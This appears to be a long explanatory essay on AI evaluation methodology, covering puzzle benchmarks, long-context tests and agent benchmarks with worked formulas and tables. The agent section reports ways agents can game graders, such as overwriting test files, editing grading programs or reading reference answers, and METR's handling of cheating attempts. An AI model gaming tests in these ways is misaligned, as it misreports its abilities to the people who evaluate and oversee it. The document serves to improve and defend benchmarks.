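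Changing the answer format can help show which kind of mistake a model makes. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asks for both each move and the resulting position. A model that chooses the right move but records the wrong position has lost track of the disks, while one that records the right position but then chooses the wrong move has misapplied the strategy.

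Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, but did worst with four or five pairs and three seats. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Gemini's success shows that it could write a long answer when the pattern was simple, but it isn't much evidence that it can plan. The three-seat puzzles have far fewer solutions and no such easy pattern, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

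### Newer models and unfinished answers

Later models get further before failing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had not collapsed by the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable, while the others often collapsed from the second level on. Newer models have replaced the best of these, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

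The study's "collapse" category brings back the original problem. Utsho and colleagues record a "fail" when a model gives a complete answer that breaks the rules, and a "collapse" when it doesn't give a complete, readable answer within its token budget. They didn't raise the budget for harder puzzles. A collapse could therefore mean that the model didn't know how to continue, ran out of tokens, or used the wrong format.

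Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, exclude from scoring any answer left unfinished because it exceeded the output limit or the context window, the total amount of text a model can process. Their benchmark gives a model rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", tells it that A is true, and asks whether the last item in the chain is true. They tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 rules, with 20 attempts at each length. With unfinished answers excluded, most of the models scored 95 percent or more on the longest chains.

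Excluding attempts that hit the output limit avoids mistaking a lack of space for a reasoning failure, but it can also bias the score. The excluded attempts aren't a random sample, because a model may write more when it is confused or going in circles. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 100 percent on the longest chains, but only 3 of its 20 attempts counted. If the other 17 had all been wrong, its score across all 20 would be 15 percent.

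In this case the high score was probably about right. Islam and colleagues also ran a version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus with a context window four times as large, and it scored 95 percent on the same chains. The results are less certain for a second part of the benchmark, where one premise contradicts the chain and the expected answer is "Indeterminate". When the contradiction came first, the version with the smaller window got 5 of the 7 attempts that counted right, or 71 percent. The other 13 attempts are missing, so its true score could be anywhere from 25 to 90 percent. When the contradiction came last, all 20 attempts ran out of room, so it had no score.

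The contradictory items also resemble the unsolvable river crossings. The prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an answer but never told the models to use it when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every conclusion. All seven models that answered without a reasoning mode scored zero or almost zero. They may have missed the contradiction, or noticed it and still given the answer that the chain supports.

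Unfinished attempts leave a range of possible scores, as do answers that a program can't extract. Evaluators can narrow that range by rerunning the unfinished attempts with a higher output limit.

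## Long texts: finding, holding and using information

The Tower of Hanoi requires a long answer to a short question. Many practical tasks instead involve a short question about a long text, such as a contract, a shelf of reports or months of chat history. Some models now accept up to a million tokens at once, but they may still answer questions about long texts badly.

### Three ways to get the wrong year

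Suppose a model receives eight years of a company's annual reports and has to say in which year revenue grew fastest. It has to find the revenue figure in each report, match the figures to the right years, and compare the growth rates. If it names the wrong year, the answer alone doesn't show whether it missed a figure, attached one to the wrong year, or compared increases in dollars instead of percentages.

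Finding the figures is a form of perception, because the model has to extract them from a few relevant sentences among thousands of others in the item. Missing a figure is therefore a perception failure, while comparing dollars instead of percentages is a reasoning failure.

Needle in a Haystack, the best-known long-text test, measures only whether a model can find information. In the test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the model must retrieve one sentence hidden at various depths in a long text. A model can do this perfectly and still be unable to collect eight figures, notice that one is missing, or calculate with them.

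Finding one relevant fact is also much easier than finding all of them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used a conventional search program to fetch the ten passages most similar to each question about a collection of news articles. The passages included at least one needed fact for 82 percent of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19 percent.

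### Evidence first, question last

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the evidence so easy to find that a failure to find it could not explain a wrong answer. They split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the text, where earlier work suggested that models find it most easily, followed by filler and then the question. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and a simple task in which the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the model must add three of them.

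To check retrieval, they asked the models in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, two small open models gave these results:

| | Accuracy, no filler (%) | Accuracy, essays (%) | Exact recitation, no filler (%) | Exact recitation, essays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
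| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Mistral-7B, sums | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |

Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU items exactly despite the essays, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. If it retrieved as well when answering as when reciting, the 30 items it failed to recite could explain at most 3 of those points. In the last row, however, Mistral's recitation fell more than its accuracy did.

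Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. They also tried putting the spaces first, which left the evidence right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. A masked problem differs from the short version only in the distance between evidence and question, which the model encodes in the position numbers of the tokens. Llama still lost accuracy in all of these conditions:

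| 30,000 tokens of filler | Sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Spaces before the evidence | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |
| Masked filler | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |

The masking result is the most informative, because a model can't be distracted by text it can't attend to. Du and colleagues connect the remaining loss to training, which may leave models poorly prepared for large distances.

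### Did the model retrieve the evidence when it answered?

The recitation check shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it out, but not that it found the evidence while answering. Copying also repeats the evidence at the end of the text, where the model needs it. The ordinary MMLU prompt called for only the number of the right option, so the model couldn't restate the problem first. Llama's 24-point loss could therefore still be partly a retrieval failure.

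Du and colleagues also had Mistral copy out the evidence from a GSM8K problem and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. Without filler, it raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent, so perhaps 6 of the 31 points gained with filler came from the extra step itself. The remaining gain of 25 points suggests that Mistral could reason about the evidence well enough once the long text was gone.

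The results for three commercial models, tested with spaces as filler, are harder to interpret. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude's score on MMLU fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so Claude probably refused to answer or used a form that the scoring program rejected. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these models because the models sometimes refused to recite.

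The table for the commercial models also contains a likely copying error. Claude's row for the sums is identical to its row for HumanEval, and the appendix has no separate results to show which is right. The numbers fit HumanEval, where 148 correct answers out of 164 make 90.2 percent, the first figure in both rows. Every other model's scores on the sums are whole percentages. Claude's real result on the sums is therefore unknown. Most of the models in the study date from 2024, and each experiment ran only once.

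An evaluator can avoid the separate run by asking for the answer and its sources together. Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of each text and had models cite the lines they used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered at least 98 percent of synthetic questions that required two facts, at every length up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens). The surrounding facts were easy to tell apart from the relevant ones, but the result shows that length alone doesn't always hurt newer models' accuracy.

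Asking for citations can change the result, however. On a harder set of questions, it raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. A missing citation doesn't prove a model missed the fact, either. In another test, GPT-4o cited the main fact 71.3 percent of the time and the second fact only 20.9 percent, but the second was general knowledge that it may not have needed to look up. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried second facts that contradicted general knowledge, so that a model could get them only from the text.

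### When the problem itself is in the middle

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the whole problem, including the question. Their Context Rot Evaluation puts a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of a text and separately varies the length and the filler. The filler is either other mathematics problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. These are some of the scores at 64,000 tokens, first at the end and then in the middle:

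| | Worked solutions (%) | Unanswered problems (%) | Neutral prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | not tested |

Each score is based on 50 problems, so small differences mean little. But MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem in the middle of a long text when the filler was prose, and failed when the filler was other mathematics problems, so position alone did not cause its failures. Across the first five models tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent for problems at the end. The models had often solved the wrong problem or repeated a solution they had just read.

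That is weak evidence that they can't do the arithmetic. A person given dozens of unanswered problems might also wonder which one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from other questions could explain part of what they call a positional effect.

At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the text brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal end-of-text scores. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for only two of the four models tested, and the other two remained 10 and 12 points below. Adding the copy changes both where the problem appears and how many times it appears. Repeating the problem in the middle, with no copy at the end, was nearly enough to restore Kimi k2.5's normal score at 8,000 tokens, raising it from 40 to 92 percent, but it left Qwen at 4 percent.

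### Scattered evidence and longer chains of reasoning

Two questions about texts of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measure three of the differences. *Evidence scope* is the share of the text that the evidence takes up. *Evidence dispersion* is the share of the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain from evidence to answer. For a text of L tokens with S tokens of evidence, spread over a span of H tokens:

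scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Suppose a 100,000-token text has two 500-token passages of evidence, and the span from the start of the first to the end of the second is 50,500 tokens. The scope is 1 percent and the dispersion is 49,500/99,000, or 0.5. A question asking which of two films came out first has a depth of two. The model looks up both years, which counts as one level because neither lookup depends on the other, and then compares them.

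The LURCH benchmark has 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. A regression on the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models estimated the effects of scope, length, depth and dispersion, each with the others held constant. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the expected score by 2.1 points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Length had a larger effect when the evidence was scattered, lowering the score by 2.0 points at high dispersion and 1.1 at low dispersion.

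The direction of these effects is fairly convincing, but they are much smaller than the abstract implies in calling the correlations strong. Adding all three properties to a predictive model that already included the task, the language model and the length improved its predictions by only about 0.6 percent. Some of the measurements were also rough, and such errors tend to hide a real effect. Two AI annotators agreed on the reasoning depth of just 65.6 percent of the questions.

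The selection of questions may hide more of it. When a source had no evidence labels, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts. This removed faulty questions, but probably also those with the hardest reasoning. Every text has at least 32,000 tokens, so LURCH can't measure how much worse the four models do on long texts than on short ones.

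### Searching a list with a limited answer

Jain and Velingker (2026) control the text more tightly in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. They give models a list of about 26,000 random words (128,000 tokens) and ask for the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The models ran on high reasoning settings, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined.

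| | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five-word run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the five-word run, eight near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the five-word run, eight near misses close by | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The first two tasks use the same kind of list, and the planted five-word run is the answer to both. The second is harder because the model has to rule out anything longer. The scores also depend heavily on the output limit, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. GPT-5.4 had 128,000 tokens available, but Jain and Velingker counted every response over 16,000 tokens as wrong. Without that rule, the same responses to the first task score 92 percent instead of 62 percent.

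Even with the full 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92 to 10 percent when shorter words let the list grow to 60,000 words without adding tokens. A text's token count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to search.

The collapse with scattered near misses is larger but also more doubtful. Each near miss is a five-word run with two middle words swapped. Even if we count only swaps of neighbouring words, two of the 120 possible orders of five words fit that description, so a random list of 26,000 words already contains about 430 near misses by chance. It is hard to see why eight more would lower Opus's score from 97 percent to 1 percent. In lists taken from real documents, scattered near misses lowered its score only from 61 to 49 percent and left GPT-5.4's at 36 percent. An error in how the random lists were built or scored would explain the pattern better than distraction,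 and evaluators should rule out such an error before relying on this result.

Putting the near misses close to the target probably makes the task easier, because several sorted-looking runs in one place stand out in a random list and reveal the target's location. The clustered condition is therefore a poor estimate of how well models resist near misses.

### Irrelevant text can shorten the reasoning

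Long texts can also affect reasoning when the model doesn't need to find anything in them. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once alone and once after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. In both cases, the full problem appeared at the end of the input.

| | Accuracy, alone (%) | Accuracy, after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
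|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model wrote less and scored lower when the prompt included irrelevant text. Rodionov and colleagues looked for signs that a model had misunderstood the task and found only brief remarks that the passage was irrelevant. Most of the missing reasoning would have followed the model's first candidate answer, when it normally checks its work. They then cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model continue. It stopped within 64 tokens in 46 percent of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, but in only 21 percent without them. The earlier reasoning was the same in both conditions,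 so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

Less checking accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers made Gemma check its work again, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the Shakespeare left in and to 71.8 percent with it removed. They then trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on problems with irrelevant text. Its reasoning returned to nearly full length on another set of mathematics problems, but 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training.

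Shorter reasoning isn't always harmful either. The paper's headline figure, a 74 percent reduction in reasoning length, comes from Gemini 3 Flash answering science questions in the second turn of a conversation, where its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

### Is length part of the capability?

If the claim is that a model can solve olympiad problems, a passage of Shakespeare is an irrelevant difficulty and the score without it is the fair one. But handling length is part of the capability when the claim is that the model can work from long reports or continue a long conversation, so leaving it out would be construct underrepresentation. Even the masked filler is relevant then, since a user may well ask about something they wrote 30,000 tokens earlier.

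Some of the difficulties in these experiments test neither capability. A test should make clear which of several dozen problems the model has to solve, and a limit on the answer shouldn't determine whether the model appears to have found five words.

A model that solves a problem presented on its own but fails it in a long text can do the reasoning the problem requires. Its reasoning may still have failed in the long text, because the Shakespeare experiment shows that irrelevant text can make a model reason less carefully even when the problem is easy to find. Long-text scores can support a claim about reasoning only alongside scores on the same problems in short texts.

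### A design that separates the causes

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 11 long-text benchmarks and found none that varied position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. An evaluator who wants to separate the causes can keep the facts the same and change the text around them. Suppose four sentences give the sales of four invented shops. A shallow question asks for all four figures. A deep question asks by how much the best-selling shop beat the average of the other three. Both need the same four sentences, so they differ in reasoning depth but not in evidence. The evaluator can then vary:

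- the length of the text, at 8,000 or 64,000 tokens
- the position of the evidence, at the start, in the middle or at the end
- its dispersion, with the four sentences in one paragraph or spread over a third of the text
- the reasoning depth, with the shallow or the deep question

The design spreads the sentences over a third of the text because sentences spread over the whole text would have no position to vary. These choices give 24 conditions. Two more conditions serve as short-text controls, each with only the four sentences and one of the questions. The filler should be prose with no other questions in it, the question should always come last, and the output limit should be high enough that no answer reaches it.

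Using the same problems in every condition makes the comparisons more precise. If two conditions give different results on one problem in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 400 problems and about 4.5 points with 50.

Suppose System G produces these scores, averaged over the three positions:

| | All four figures (%) | Best shop against the average (%) |
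|---|---|---|
| Short text | 99 | 90 |
| 64,000 tokens, one paragraph | 97 | 84 |
| 64,000 tokens, spread out | 88 | 70 |

Without the short-text result of 90 percent on the same questions, G's 70 percent on the long text would look like weak reasoning. If the long text only made the figures harder to find, G should score about 80 percent in the last row (88 × 90/99), assuming that the problems with missed figures are otherwise no harder than the rest. Its actual score is 10 points lower, which suggests that G sometimes finds the figures but uses them badly in a long text.

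To test this, the evaluator can have G copy out the figures and then answer the deep question in a new prompt that contains only its copy. A rise to about 80 percent would show that G can reason over the figures it finds when the long text is removed. The short-text control needs the same two steps, in case the extra pass itself helps.

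## Agent tests: tools, environments and graders

An agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so its input keeps growing and depends partly on its own earlier actions. The grader usually checks what the agent leaves behind, such as a changed database or a repaired program. Faults in the instructions, the tools or the grader can make an agent lose the point even when its reasoning is sound. Some also give the point to an agent that did no reasoning.

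### One task from instruction to grade

Suppose a benchmark tests customer-service agents for an airline. A second AI model plays a customer who wants to move a booking to the cheapest flight the next day and take the refund as a gift card. The agent has the airline's policy document and tools for searching flights and changing bookings. At the end, a program compares the airline's database with a reference copy that contains the correct booking and refund.

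A capable agent could fail this task in several ways. "Cheapest" might mean the fare alone or the fare plus baggage fees, and the reference copy matches only one reading. The simulated customer might mistakenly ask for the refund on a credit card. The search tool might time out, or the agent might check the policy so carefully that it reaches the limit on steps. If two flights cost the same, the grader might accept only one.

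An incapable agent could also pass. If the policy forbids changing this ticket, the right response is to refuse, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database matching the reference copy. If the grader only searches the reply for the right flight number, an agent can pass by listing every flight. An agent with access to the file system might find the reference copy or edit the grading program.

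We can put both kinds of error into one formula. Let T be the share of tasks that the agent has the skill to do, f the share of those that it fails anyway because of the test, and g the share of the other tasks that it passes anyway. Its score is:

S = T(1 − f) + (1 − T)g

With f at 10 percent and g at 15 percent, three agents would score as follows:

| Tasks the agent has the skill to do (%) | Score (%) |
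|---|---|
| 20 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 82.5 |

The middle agent's score is exactly right, but 12 of every 100 of its tasks have the wrong grade. The gap between the weakest and strongest agents shrinks from 70 points to 52.5, and a perfect agent could score only 90. In real tests, f and g can also differ between agents. For example, one agent may discover how to edit the grading program while the others never look for a way to do so.

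Tool problems are common in agent tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10 percent. Adding a tool is a substitution test, so a gain is fairly good evidence that the agent could do the rest of the task. An error count is weaker evidence, because an agent can also cause a tool error by calling a working tool with the wrong arguments.

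Agents that work through a screen can misread it too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model should succeed at it half the time. In a note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception.

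### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part checklist based on problems like these. *Task validity* requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* requires that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including whether developers publish their data and code, disclose known weaknesses and give statistical uncertainty.

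They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, faults in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Eight of the ten did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design or implementation. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every deliberately impossible task | An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% |
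| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness overestimated by about 31 points |
| WebArena, website tasks | The grader ignores extra content and accepts some empty answers | Overestimate of 1.4 to 5.2% |
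| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent underestimated by 28 points |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could gain from the fault, which may be far more than the agents on the leaderboard did gain. A GPT-4o agent scored 35 percent on the airline tasks, less than the 38 percent scored by an agent that did nothing, so it must have failed some of the impossible tasks by making a change it should have refused. Subtracting 38 points from every score, as one might to correct for guessing, would therefore be wrong. Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately would be better, since doing nothing scores zero on the possible ones.

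The OSWorld figure may also be an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28 percent), so the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and replace the files without the password. Any program would pass a replacement test that only checks whether 1 equals 1. Replacing the tests takes some skill, but not the skill needed to build the requested feature.

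Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. This error raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents also kept passing the same attack in trial runs, which revealed another shortcut. Closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

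Zhu and colleagues chose ten popular benchmarks to cover a range of skills, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The figures describe the versions available in 2025, which developers may have since repaired. The faults are easy to demonstrate, however, and the checklist recommends a simple way to find some of them, which is to write a program that solves each task automatically. If the program can't pass, the task or the grader is probably broken. Running an agent that does nothing tests for the opposite fault, a task that an agent can pass without doing the work.

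In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow a stated answer format as a true failure, whereas Bean and colleagues would let a model retry. The stricter rule suits tests of an agent whose output goes straight into another program, but not tests meant to support a claim about reasoning.

### Checking each tool against its description

An agent knows its tools mainly through their descriptions and the messages they return. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether the tools in four benchmarks match what agents read about them. For most of the tools, they turned the description into an *executable contract*, a list of conditions that must hold before the tool acts and changes it must then make. A program ran the tool in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the stored data before and after. They confirmed seven defects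 among 34 tools that are supposed to change something, and one fault in a benchmark's grading.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code carries it out and the record doesn't change. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it.

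The grader then treats the success message as evidence of the write. Of the 150 tasks that require a write, it grades 60 entirely from the transcript, which contains the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. For the other 90, it also checks some stored data, but it never reads back the record the agent was supposed to change.

The 12 models in the MedAgentBench paper scored between 0 and 71.33 percent on these tasks. The scores are still evidence that a model can compose the right request, which is most of the difficulty in many of the tasks, but not that it can leave a patient's record in the right state. The design could penalise a careful agent, because one that checks the record after sending a request won't find the change and may send the request again.

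Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplified environment as harmless if the agent is told about the simplification, so correcting the description is as good a repair as correcting the code. They also found a calendar tool in AgentDojo that does not match its description, according to which cancelled events will no longer appear in the calendar. The tool marks the event as cancelled, but the tools that list events still return it. At least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 tools that change data did not match their descriptions. The researchers do not report a rate for any other benchmark.

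A defect in a tool affects a score only if an agent triggers it. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a tool for adding mobile data is supposed to work only on active phone lines, but the check for this was disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The grader gave full marks to all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all of them with a repaired one. But none of the benchmark's reference solutions that they replayed added data to a suspended line, and they do not claim that the defect changed any published score.

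Their checking program also detected only 11 of the 51 faults they planted in real tools, and it wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases they had designed to look like faults. Seven of the eight main findings came from people reading the code. A tool that passes the check may therefore still be defective, and the true number of mismatches in AgentDojo is probably higher than five.

### Full marks without the intended skill

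An agent may be able to earn points through a shortcut even if the tools and the grader work as described. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. They had an AI judge read the records of completed runs to check whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent received credit for the result.

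In AutoLab, one of 15 audited benchmarks, the judge found a shortcut that affected the score in about two-thirds of 36 runs. One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted the best design, which was already public, and received full credit with no sign of having searched for a design itself. That credit is justified if the task is meant to test whether the agent can supply a good sorting network, but the run is almost no evidence that the agent can discover one.

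The two-thirds figure is approximate. Shao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on other benchmarks but not on AutoLab. In one of those comparisons, it found 29 of 38 cases in which an agent had copied from a source paper, and raised 2 false alarms among 12 genuine solutions. They also measure how much a shortcut inflates a score:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

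This is a substitution test in reverse, removing help the agent was never meant to have. Shao and colleagues could make the comparison in five cases, where the inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. None of the five came from AutoLab, so the audit shows that AutoLab scores often didn't require the intended skill, but it doesn't show how far they would fall without the shortcuts.

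Denying agents credit for shortcuts can understate their ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The lower figure is easier to defend, but it treats every cheating attempt as evidence that the model lacked the skill. Rerunning those tasks with the shortcuts removed would give better evidence than either scoring rule.

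### Two scores that were too low

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, December 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Kapoor raised that score to 95 percent after correcting grading errors that Nicholas Carlini had found. The same model had scored 42 percent in the benchmark's standard harness, so the grading errors were not the only reason for its low original score.

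Many of the errors came from the way the benchmark allowed for small variations in results. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula for such an interval is:

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s

If the runs give 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, the interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.97, which is generous. But if the code gives the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an agent fails if its computer rounds the last digit differently.

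Kirgis and colleagues summarise the case as a 17 percent underestimate caused by overly strict intervals. Kapoor also reports that some tasks were ambiguous and that the grader had rejected valid interpretations of them. Together, these problems affected eight tasks. Kapoor removed a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The 17 percent figure is a difference in percentage points, and it makes up about three-quarters of the 22 points that the agent had originally lost.

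When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored around 20 percent and hardly anyone noticed these faults. In the formula above, wrongly failed tasks lower an agent's score by T × f points, so the loss grows with the agent's skill. They also make up a larger share of a better agent's failures. If f is 10 percent and there are no false passes, they account for about 2 percent of failures when T is 20 percent, but almost half when T is 90 percent. Kapoor therefore recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand. People should also check some of the passes, because correcting failures alone can only raise a score.

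The other correction concerns HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons. Citing a METR post, Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks in January and listed scoring errors, confusing descriptions and ease of cheating among the main reasons for changing or removing tasks. It rewrote the definitions of 40 of the original 170 tasks and removed 15 others, but did not say how much each kind of fault had affected the scores.

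METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes, with a confidence interval from 59 to 252. If the 16 percent refers to the time horizon, it is small compared with that uncertainty. But the interval describes how the estimate might vary with a different sample of tasks and runs, and doesn't account for a bug that rejects valid work.

Mistakes can also occur after grading. To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting an error in this calculation. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, although the agents' work and grades had not changed.

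### Time and token limits

An agent that runs out of time or tokens usually gets the same zero as one that took a wrong approach. Kirgis and colleagues report that when time limits interrupt many runs, small improvements in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. They also cite cybersecurity tests in which each tenfold increase in tokens used raised performance by about the same amount.

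Scores at a single budget can therefore give the wrong idea of which agent is better. Suppose Agent H scores 40 percent with a million tokens and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in budget, while Agent J scores 35 percent and gains 20. H leads by 5 points at a million tokens, but J leads by 5 at ten million. Reporting scores at both budgets would show this, but the second run costs ten times as much.

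METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that catches some of these problems. METR staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each test task six times, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and check whether the model had enough tokens. Human reviewers examine runs that may involve cheating and decide whether to change the score. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, although the runs should need only about a day.

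Whether a limit distorts the score depends on what the score is used to claim. A score obtained on a tight budget understates what an agent can do in a cyberattack if an attacker could afford to run it for longer. The same budget is fair for testing how well a particular product works at a particular price.

### Refusal and withheld effort

Agents also fail tasks they could do because they don't try. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which a model declines the task, from soft refusals, in which it stops working without explanation. Benchmarks often score both as failures. This adds construct-irrelevant variance if the score is meant to measure capability, but refusals should count if it is meant to measure what customers will get from the model.

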